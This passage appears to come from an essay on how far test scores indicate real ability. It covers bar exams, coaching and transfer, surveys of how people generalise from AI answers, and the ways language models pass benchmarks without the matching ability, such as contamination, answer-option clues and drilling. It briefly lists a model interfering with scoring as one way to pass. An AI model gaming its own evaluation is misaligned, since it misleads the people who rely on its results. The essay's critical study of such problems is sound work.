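with the arcsine in radians. If r is 0, the probability is 50 per cent, as it would be if the employer drew lots. At r = 0.3 it is 60 per cent and at r = 0.5 it is 67 per cent. The published estimates from 0.22 to 0.51 correspond to probabilities from 57 to 67 per cent. An employer who takes on thousands of people a year should care about this difference. Someone trying to judge a single candidate will often be wrong at either end of the range. Extreme scores are more helpful. At r = 0.3, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above the average has just under a three in four chance of being better than average at the job.

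Tests that resemble the job do not necessarily predict performance much better. Sackett and colleagues put work samples, in which candidates carry out part of the job itself, at only 0.33. Tests of job knowledge reached 0.40, and structured interviews, in which every candidate faces the same planned questions, were highest at 0.42. Relevance does matter, since the observed correlation was 0.31 for knowledge tests written for the job in question and 0.22 for all knowledge tests, some of which had little to do with the job. Perhaps work samples do no better because they show what people can do on a day when they are trying hard, while a supervisor sees what they do all year.

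### Bar scores and lawyers

In *Putting the bar to the test*, David Faigman and colleagues compared bar exam scores with ratings of lawyers' effectiveness in Nevada. Of the 1,414 recently admitted lawyers they wrote to, 524 took part. The lawyers named supervisors, peers and a judge who could assess them, and the researchers asked these people to rate them on 26 aspects of effective lawyering, using scales from earlier research.

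The scores had little to do with the ratings. Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, quotes the researchers as calling the relationship for the multiple-choice part "negligible, although positive". Scores on the written parts were no more closely related to the ratings overall, although they correlated modestly with the ratings given by judges. UC Law SF (2025), Faigman's university, says the findings helped bring about a reform of Nevada's exam.

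The study may well understate the connection. It leaves out graduates who never passed, so restriction of range applies, although the scores came from first attempts and some of the lawyers may have failed once. The lawyers also suggested their own assessors, and few people would nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them. The results are good evidence against ranking licensed lawyers by their bar scores, but much weaker evidence against Kane's claim, which was only that people who lack the skills on the exam should not be allowed to represent clients. If lawyers need only a certain minimum of those skills, scores above the minimum could be unrelated to effectiveness even though the exam keeps out people who fall below it.

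*Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) avoided the problem of missing data on people who fail by studying 485 applicants, who took both a typical bar exam and a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. It found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. However, the second measure was also a test and involved no real clients.

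Faigman and colleagues discuss two smaller pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed the bar exam on the second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline later as those who passed on the first. But discipline is a crude measure, because it affected only about one in 400 American lawyers in 2019, and some offences, such as failing to keep clients informed, have little to do with legal knowledge. In the other study, Foster gave a simulated multiple-choice exam to 16 lawyers with outstanding reputations. None of them would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The sample was small and the lawyers had no reason to try hard, but the result is consistent with the exam testing a good deal that lawyers learn for it and then forget. If so, a score means something different for a recent graduate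 than for a lawyer with 30 years in practice.

### Coaching and training

Preparing for a test can weaken the link between A and B even among the people the test was designed for. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, criticize the bar exam for favouring candidates who can pay for a commercial course and spend eight to ten weeks studying full time. Candidates spend part of that time learning law, which should make them better lawyers as well as better candidates. But a course can also teach them to spot the wrong options in a multiple-choice question or guess which topics will come up. In item response theory, this makes the questions easier for coached candidates without changing θ, so an examiner who does not know about the coaching will overestimate θ.

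Coaching probably has only a modest effect on scores if the test is well made. Donald Powers and Donald Rock (1999) surveyed more than 4,000 people who had taken the SAT, an American college admission test. About 500 of them had attended coaching courses, and their gains from coaching were far smaller than the coaching companies claimed. A few extra points will seldom make a weak candidate look strong, but they can easily turn a fail into a pass.

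Training in a real skill has a similar limitation. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth (1901) had people practise judging the areas of rectangles until they were good at it, then tested them on larger areas and other shapes. The improvement carried over only in part. They concluded that getting better at one mental function need not improve others, even those with the same name, and that training helps with a new task to the extent that the two tasks share elements. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons or working memory exercises improve general cognitive ability or school results. Better-designed experiments showed smaller benefits, and the benefit was close to zero when the comparison group was given another activity.

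This is consistent with Spearman's table, in which all the scores correlate with one another. The table compares people who differ in talent, health, schooling and much else, while a training experiment changes only one skill in a person. Skilled chess players tend to score above average on tests of cognitive ability, probably in part because people with high ability get further in chess and stick with it.

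Weak transfer counts somewhat against mutualism, in which every ability is supposed to help the others, but does not refute it. With the weight of 0.2 used above, a course that raised one ability by half a standard deviation would eventually raise the other by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which a small experiment could easily miss. The model also describes years of development rather than weeks of lessons.

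An observer therefore needs to know how a person became good at A. If somebody plays chess well after the usual mixture of talent, interest and practice, it is reasonable to guess that she is also good at mathematics. If her parents put her through hundreds of hours of chess lessons hoping to improve her mathematics, playing equally well is weaker evidence that she is good at mathematics.

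## How do people generalise from what they have seen a machine do?

Brooks relied mainly on memory for his claim that observers apply the human pattern to machines. Since 2023, researchers have tested the claim by showing people some of a machine's answers and asking what else they expect it to get right. The results partly support Brooks. People do apply the human pattern to machines, though less strictly than to each other, and a silly mistake can lead them to underestimate a machine.

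### What one answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected the most data. They study the "human generalisation function", the rule by which people revise their belief about a model's success on one question after seeing its answer to another. In their notation, a person who has seen model f's answer to question x′ assigns probability b(x | x′, f) to the model answering question x correctly.

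Researchers used an online survey to measure how people generalise from an LLM's answers. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely an LLM was to get it right. They then saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. One benchmark covers academic subjects and practical fields such as law and business, and the other consists of tasks meant to be hard for LLMs.

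In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no beliefs. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is no reason to expect correct arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the later pairs from those it rated most likely to do so. The 18,972 judgements in their data therefore contain far more belief changes than random pairs would have produced. The data can be used to study how people generalise, but not to estimate how often they do.

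Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the model's answer was correct. People's generalisations must therefore have a good deal in common, or BERT could not have learned to predict them. Its predictions suggest that wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change beliefs. For random pairs, it gave a 46 per cent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Difficulty seems to matter as well. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

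Some of the generalisations were mistaken. Respondents who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that a second puzzle with almost the same wording would be solved too. Llama-2, a model from Meta, solved the first puzzle but failed the second. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a simple sum wrong, although people had taken success on the first as a sign of success on the second.

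### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the share of the benchmark that question x makes up, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then the sum over x of p(x)t(x, f(x)), with the same p for every model. In ordinary use, people choose the questions. They give a model the work they think it can do, so the mix of questions depends on what they believe about that model. Vafa and colleagues write this mix as h(x|f) and define human-deployed performance as

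Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

This goes up if the model gets better at answering, but also if people learn which questions not to ask it.

They illustrate the difference with two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose that a user correctly works out that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. Its human-deployed performance is 1 × 1 = 1. After seeing the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, she assumes that it can do all three kinds of mathematics and gives it equal amounts of each. Its performance is

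(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3

On a benchmark with equal numbers of the three kinds of question, the weaker model would score 1/3 and the stronger one 2/3. In use, the weaker model does better, because the user relies on a pattern that holds for students. Nearly everyone who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, and she assumes the same of a model for which it is false.

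She is better off with the weaker model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Say she has 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model answers 100 correctly and leaves her to do 200 herself. The stronger one answers 200 correctly and 100 incorrectly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If she knew about the gap in the stronger model's abilities, she could get 200 right answers from it and no wrong ones.

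Vafa and colleagues also prove something more general. Take any two models, neither of them always right or always wrong, where one gets right every question that the other does. There is always some way of choosing questions under which the weaker model comes out ahead. The proof does not show that people actually choose this way, so they went on to compare eight real models, the newest of them from 2023 or early 2024. They had BERT predict what people would believe about each model, and scored the match between beliefs and answers like this:

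score = t × b + α(1 − t)(1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model scores better when people trust its right answers and distrust its wrong ones. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. A user with α = 1 relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong, while a user with α = 99 relies on it only if she is at least 99 per cent sure it is right.

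When α, the weight given to mistakes, was 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. When α was 99, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people become overconfident in them.

This conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scoring is a bigger problem. Vafa and colleagues divide each model's total by the most it could have earned, and with α = 99 the right answers hardly count, so the score is roughly people's average distrust of the model's wrong answers. People's predicted belief in those answers was a little over 60 per cent for both models. The number of wrong answers drops out of the calculation, although it matters a lot to users. If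 one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and another gets 50 wrong, and people trust about 60 per cent of the wrong answers in each case, they would accept 12 mistakes from the better model and 30 from the worse one. The comparison shows that people were about equally bad at telling where a strong model and a weak one would fail, not that the strong one would have done them more harm.

The ranking is also out of date, because much more capable models have replaced all eight. The survey of beliefs is less dated because it was about an unnamed LLM, but Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they get to know the technology.

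### Do people expect a machine's abilities to go together?

The user in the calculus example errs by treating the machine as a person. An earlier experiment suggests that people may see a machine's abilities as even more closely connected than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics, in 16 sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds then saw the actual scores.

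Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to infer from these estimates what abilities people attributed to their partners. In the simplest model, a participant attributes one overall ability to the partner. A more complicated model includes a separate ability for each subject and estimates how strongly the participant expects these abilities to correlate.

The more complicated model fitted better for both kinds of partner, so people did allow that a machine could be better at some subjects than others. But the correlations they assumed were significantly higher for AI partners than for human ones, even among participants who had been seeing their partner's real scores. Of these participants, those with a low-scoring AI partner lowered their estimates for all four subjects after the first round, although their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low on average.

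Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It was a mistake about these AI partners, but the design more or less guaranteed that. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers picked language models subject by subject to match the human partners' scores, so one "AI system" could be several models combined to have a person's strengths and weaknesses. Expecting closely related abilities might be more accurate for a single real model, so the experiment is better evidence of what people expect than of whether their expectations are wrong.

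The result still fits poorly with the assumption about observers in Brooks's argument, because people who simply applied the human pattern would have assumed the same correlations for both kinds of partner. Participants also relied less on their sense of their own performance when judging a machine. Those who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimates for an AI partner changed much less.

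In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (February 2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied how beliefs carry over between quite different tasks. In their experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on checking grammar, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures, with ten trials of each in varying order. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that 30 per cent were right in grammar, 60 in planning and 90 with pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

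If one participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was typically about 3 points higher at the start of the next. The difference was about 4 points in an analysis that did not account for some people being more optimistic about the assistant throughout. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the participant's own estimate.

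Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. A user who knows nothing else about an assistant's planning should give some weight to how it did at grammar, unless the two abilities are unrelated across assistants. If they correlated at 0.3, and accuracy varied equally on both tasks, adjusting by about 3 points for every 10 would be right. Most school subjects in Spearman's table correlated at 0.5 or more. By that standard, these participants did not generalise too much, and they did not treat one good result as a guarantee of another.

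### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People also have to decide how much a particular success or failure means, and for this they rely on how hard the task seems to them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They model it by assuming that people perceive the difficulty of a task for an AI system as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the system

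If λ is 1, people assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for the machine, and if λ is 0, they judge the machine without regard to what they find hard.

On the very easy exam question in the discussion of item response theory, a candidate two standard deviations below the average is about seven times as likely to give a wrong answer as an average candidate, while the examiner learns almost nothing from a right answer. An observer who sees a machine fail an easy question will reason in the same way and conclude that the machine is weak, but this is justified only if the question was easy for the machine too.

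To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the problems right, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. It failed about a fifth of the easy problems and about a fifth of the hard ones, a pattern that no human participant showed.

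They then paid people to predict results on these problems. 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. When a problem's failure rate among people was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chances by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. Participants were right that human difficulty matters less for ChatGPT, but it mattered far less than they expected. Each participant then saw one result on a different problem. A failure lowered their estimates more if people found the problem easy, and a success raised them more if people found it hard.

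These results fit Brooks's assumption better than Kelly and colleagues' results do. People applied the human pattern to ChatGPT at about half strength, but ChatGPT did not follow it at all. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that ChatGPT has since changed, so their figures on its mathematics do not describe current models. That change does not affect their figures on what people expected.

A second experiment shows the same habit working against a machine. It used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a website for parents. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and gave a useless answer. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of these failures. One group saw mistakes a person might plausibly make, and the other saw equally useless but stranger ones. As an illustration, they imagine a parent asking which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car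 to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both unhelpful, but the second seems much odder.

In the group that saw the stranger mistakes, belief in Dewey's performance fell 80 per cent further than in the other group, and trust fell 75 per cent further. At the end, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles on parenting. In this group 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent in the other. Fewer also went on to use it, but this result is less certain because the numbers were so small (about 6 people in this group and 15 in the other). Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful, so somebody who gave up on it after reading about baby food was probably underestimating it.

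In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected to find the same thing in a new setting and mostly did not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

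People who had seen more failures bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Those who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The type of failure affected how useful participants said they expected AI to be, though the effect was only just significant on a one-sided test. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five simple failures bid less than those who had seen five complex ones.

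The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The estimated difference was about 1 cent with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could be as much as 3 cents, the same as the effect of two extra failures. But the result suggests that people don't always react to a machine's mistakes as strongly as they did to Dewey's. This may be because participants could see where the tool failed. The diagrams came in order of complexity and the failures were all at one end, so anyone who noticed could work out which diagrams to bid on. The parents who saw Dewey's mistakes had no such pattern to go by.

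### Overestimation and experience

According to Brooks's first law, people who see an AI system do something overestimate what else it can do. In Kelly and colleagues' study, participants who got no feedback did expect too much of an AI partner. On average, they estimated its score at 3.0 points out of 12 above their own, and a human partner's at 0.8 points above. The researchers had given both kinds of partner nearly the same accuracy, so the extra 2.2 points were mostly unjustified. But these participants hadn't yet seen the AI do anything, so they must already have had high expectations before the study.

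People raise their estimate of a machine's ability when it solves a problem that people find hard, and lower it when it fails an easy one. ChatGPT's results in mathematics justified neither reaction, because how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Brooks's law covers only the first reaction, and the parents who turned away from Dewey are an example of the second. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's beliefs more often than right ones do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people only ever overestimated machines.

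Seeing real scores helped participants in the trivia experiment judge their partners, but only partly. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and not much afterwards. After all 16 sets, they still rated high-scoring AI partners about 0.6 points above equally good human ones. For low-scoring partners, the gap was about 0.2 points.

Biswas and colleagues measured the speed of learning by comparing it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In their version, a correct revision after the t-th answer is

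(result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n₀ is how firm the initial belief was, expressed as a number of earlier answers. They worked out n₀ for each participant by asking beforehand what they would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Take someone who starts at 70 per cent with n₀ = 4. After one wrong answer she should go down by 0.7/5, or 14 points, to 56 per cent. Participants moved about half as far as the formula required, which in this case would leave her at 63.

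A slow learner keeps her initial error for longer. If the assistant gets only three of the first ten answers right, the same person should end up at 41 per cent, but with revisions half the proper size she would still be at about 56. Someone who started out too pessimistic would likewise be slow to recognise how good an assistant was. The bids for the diagram tool show a similar caution. Someone who did not mind risk would bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the average bids correspond to chances of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, when participants had watched the tool succeed on 90, 70 and 50 per cent of diagrams. A 40-point drop in its record lowered their bids by the equivalent of only 12 points. The bids may have been low overall because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, and perhaps doubted that they could.

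Doubt of this kind can also stop people from learning about a system at all. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to look up information and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, the students often blamed their own phrasing. Someone who explains every failure this way has no reason to think less of the system.

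In a third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants much more practice. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw after each decision whether the one they chose had solved it. Half the problems were labelled blue and half green. People solved 78 per cent of the blue problems and 23 per cent of the green ones, while the AI system solved 66 per cent of each. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI system, for an average success rate of 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for giving everything to the AI system.

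Even after 60 decisions, many participants chose to give all the problems to the AI system. How many did so depended on how the researchers presented it. In one version, the system had a name and typed out its answers as if at a keyboard, and the text described it as taking actions. Of the 59 people who saw this version, 34 per cent gave it all the problems and 55 per cent found the best policy. The other version presented the same system as a neutral "black box". Of the 58 people who saw that version, 15 per cent gave it all the problems and 73 per cent found the best policy.

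Some of these wrong decisions were probably bad luck. A participant who tried both options 15 times on blue problems would be trying to detect a difference of 12 points with a standard error of about 16, and more than one time in five the AI system would have looked at least as good. But luck affected both versions alike, so it doesn't explain why the human-like one did worse. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human-like system encourages people to think in terms of a single level of ability, so if it beats people on the hard problems, they conclude that it must be better on the easy ones too.

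People can learn patterns of performance that no human would show. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people can often predict when and how an AI system will misclassify an image, although some of its mistakes still baffle them. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are far better than people at arithmetic and useless at everything else. This misleads nobody, because a calculator's limits are obvious. They suggest testing whether people still cope when a tool's limits are not obvious, for example if its failures depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect such failures to put people off more than failures on simple diagrams did.

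## How can a machine pass a test without the ability it marks in a person?

Readers of a model's exam results seldom know how the model got them, and it may have used a method that is rare among human candidates. Bayes' rule shows why the method matters. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate has the ability by

P(pass given ability) ÷ P(pass given no ability)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who have an ability pass the test for it, and that 5 per cent of people without it also pass. People with the ability are then 18 times as likely to pass, so if half the people tested have it, about 95 per cent of those who pass have it. Now suppose that 90 per cent of models with the ability pass, but some other method lets 60 per cent of models without it pass too. Models with the ability are then only 1.5 times as likely to pass, so if half the models tested have it,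 60 per cent of those that pass have it.

Researchers have described at least five ways a machine can pass a test without the ability that a pass indicates in a person. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the model may use clues in the answer options, or its developer may have trained it on similar tasks. The model may also be able to define a concept but not apply it, or it may interfere with the scoring. These problems break different links in Kane's chain from score to decision, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

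### Questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It breaks the generalisation link, which treats a score on the questions asked as a sign of how the candidate would do on similar ones. If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and can work out a share q of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)q

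A model that can solve half of the questions on a test and has memorized the answers to 40 per cent of the rest will score 70 per cent, but only 50 per cent on new questions.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified was open to contamination from the start. Its 500 problems are issues that users had reported in 12 public Python projects and programmers had already fixed. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and solves the problem if its fix passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

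OpenAI produced the Verified set in 2024 by having engineers remove badly posed problems from an older benchmark, and it has now stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains how the company looked for contamination. GPT-5 prompted three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced official fixes or details of the problem text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

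A model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it anyway. Better evidence of memory comes from problems that programming ability alone is not enough to solve. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a detail that the description left out, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for features that the description never mentioned. These faults belong to the scoring link and lower scores, because the tests reject correct work. But they also give an advantage to a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned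 the parameter and the version of the software that had introduced it.

About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, are faulty. A programmer who had never seen the fixes and solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent. The best model had scored 80.9 per cent when OpenAI published its audit, so better programming could raise the top score only slightly. Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

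The audit shows that contamination exists, but measuring how much it adds to scores requires comparing old questions with new ones. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 got 65 per cent of published physics questions right and 26 per cent of newly generated ones. If contamination explained the whole gap, the formula above implies that GPT-4 remembered the answers to about 53 per cent of the published questions. However, this assumes that the two sets were equally hard, which is difficult to ensure when writing new questions.

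A drop in scores on altered questions is easy to misread, as the benchmark GSM-Symbolic shows. Its creators took 100 published school mathematics questions and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the variants, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models. A model that struggles with one variant of a question will probably struggle with the others, so the 50 variants are not independent evidence. Once the analysis allowed for this, the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. The paper also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the benchmark's creators had claimed. After allowing for the size of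 the numbers, the difference was no longer significant in half of those 8 models.

Długosz and colleagues then reworded the worked examples that the models saw before each question, or asked for the answer as a short program. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. A comparison with only 100 original questions can miss a small effect, so contamination may still have helped some models a little. But these results are poor evidence for the sweeping conclusion about reasoning, and all eight models were small. Much more capable models now exist.

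High scores have not generally collapsed on questions that no model had seen, as they would if contamination were the main reason for them. Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, although experts had written new problems for it and Epoch had kept them private to prevent contamination. Fodor has a different objection to FrontierMath, that its problems have numerical answers and nobody checks the reasoning behind them. In programming, OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's probe found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and less severe, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

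### Answers that give themselves away

In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is among the options, and something about it may distinguish it from the wrong ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this could help. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

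| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone (%) | Blind guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 39 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 41 | 10 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 34 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83 | 50 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51 | 10 |

The clues probably get in when the test's makers invent the wrong answers. MMLU-Pro has ten options where MMLU has four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. Adding them should have made guessing harder, but the trained model did slightly better. Clues are also hard to remove. TruthfulQA's makers knew that the right answer was often the odd one out, so their new version has only one wrong answer per question, but the trained model still chose correctly 83 per cent of the time.

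Contamination helps only with particular questions, whereas clues of this sort help with any question written in the same way, including new ones. The score therefore still generalises to similar test questions. The inference fails when the score is extrapolated to real work, because a client who asks for legal advice doesn't supply four answers, one of which an examiner has carefully made the best.

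A model that can answer half the questions in MMLU-Pro and guesses blindly on the rest would score 55 per cent. If it used the clues in the options as well as the trained model did, it would score about 70. But that model was trained only to answer from the options. Without that training, the same model reached 23 per cent from the options alone, which would give a score of about 61. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model might not use such clues when it is given the question.

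A more direct test of the format's effect used hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check. The model Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem with and without multiple-choice options. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its results on the two versions scored only 0.26. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model was right with the options and wrong without them. The options may have helped in legitimate ways, for instance by revealing that the model's own answer was wrong, but a user who needs an answer from scratch won't have options to provide.

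Choosing well without the question can also take knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options alone and studied the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. All 12 did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56 per cent of a set of school science questions right. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often a model ruled out options that were false, or guessed the question and answered that. When a model guessed the question on the science set, its guess matched the real question 83 per cent of the time if its answer was right, and 9 per cent of the time if its answer was wrong. It takes some knowledge of science to work out a question from its answer options, although Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had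 seen the questions before. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* (2026) turns this distinction into a check for test makers. It flags an item as faulty only if models can answer it from the options without seeing the question, and guess the question incorrectly. One candidate would be an item Balepur and colleagues examined, which asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. A model that couldn't see the question chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

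Students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. To the extent that they do, estimates of how often people with a given score are competent already account for lucky and cunning guessers. A model's use of clues therefore makes its score misleading only if the model relies on them more than people do. An experiment that removes the question can't show whether it does if only models are tested.

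A machine can also pass a test because the question resembles a famous one. In the false-belief test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the candidate has to say where Sally will look for it. Models pass easily, but the story is so well known that they may be repeating the usual answer. Earlier research found that GPT-3 passed such tests but failed when researchers changed a detail that mattered. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, in case newer models had trained on the published ones. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes" himself. When Anthropic's Claude answered without reasoning first, it said that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

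With reasoning switched on, Claude scored 10 out of 10 on ten of the fourteen stories, up from 7 when it answered straight away. The other reasoning models, including GPT-5, scored between 8.5 and 9 on those ten. Nearly all the models failed completely on the remaining four. In one of these, a flower lies on top of a chest, not inside it, so a character who comes back into the room should see at once that somebody has moved it. de Haan and colleagues suspect that such changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

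This failure breaks the generalisation link, because the examiner could just as well have asked about the altered story. Most of the failure reported for GPT-3 had gone by 2026, but some remained. However, the study used only two stories for each kind of change and did not report how people do on them. Some answer keys in this field are also debatable. In another test in the same study, a very smart child who wants to avoid being found immediately hides in the more obvious but better-concealed of two places. The official explanation is a double bluff. Some models considered it, then decided that the child just wanted the better cover, and lost marks for an answer that a sensible person might give.

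### Drilling

A developer can raise a model's score without using any of the test's questions, by training it on many tasks of the same kind. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested this as one reason models do so well on tests and still make basic mistakes. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like the first student but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more.

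Sutskever also explained how this could happen without anyone intending it. In the first stage of training, developers use nearly all the text they can get. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it based on its grades. Someone has to choose these tasks, and he thinks people who want good results on release day take their ideas from the tests.

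Fresh competition problems would not expose this, because the first student would solve those too. The extrapolation link fails between competitions and the rest of a programmer's work. To detect this failure, researchers need to check whether training on one kind of task also improves results on others. Fodor describes an experiment in which training models on the practice sections of several reading and question-answering benchmarks doubled their performance, but training on some of the benchmarks made the models worse at others. He also cites an estimate that familiarity with the type of task added about 20 percentage points to GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks.

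Drilling does not have to spoil a comparison between models. Let a model's score be g + d, where g is the ability that also helps with other work and d is the gain from drilling, and suppose that the two are unrelated across models. The correlation between the score and g is then

√( var(g) ÷ (var(g) + var(d)) )

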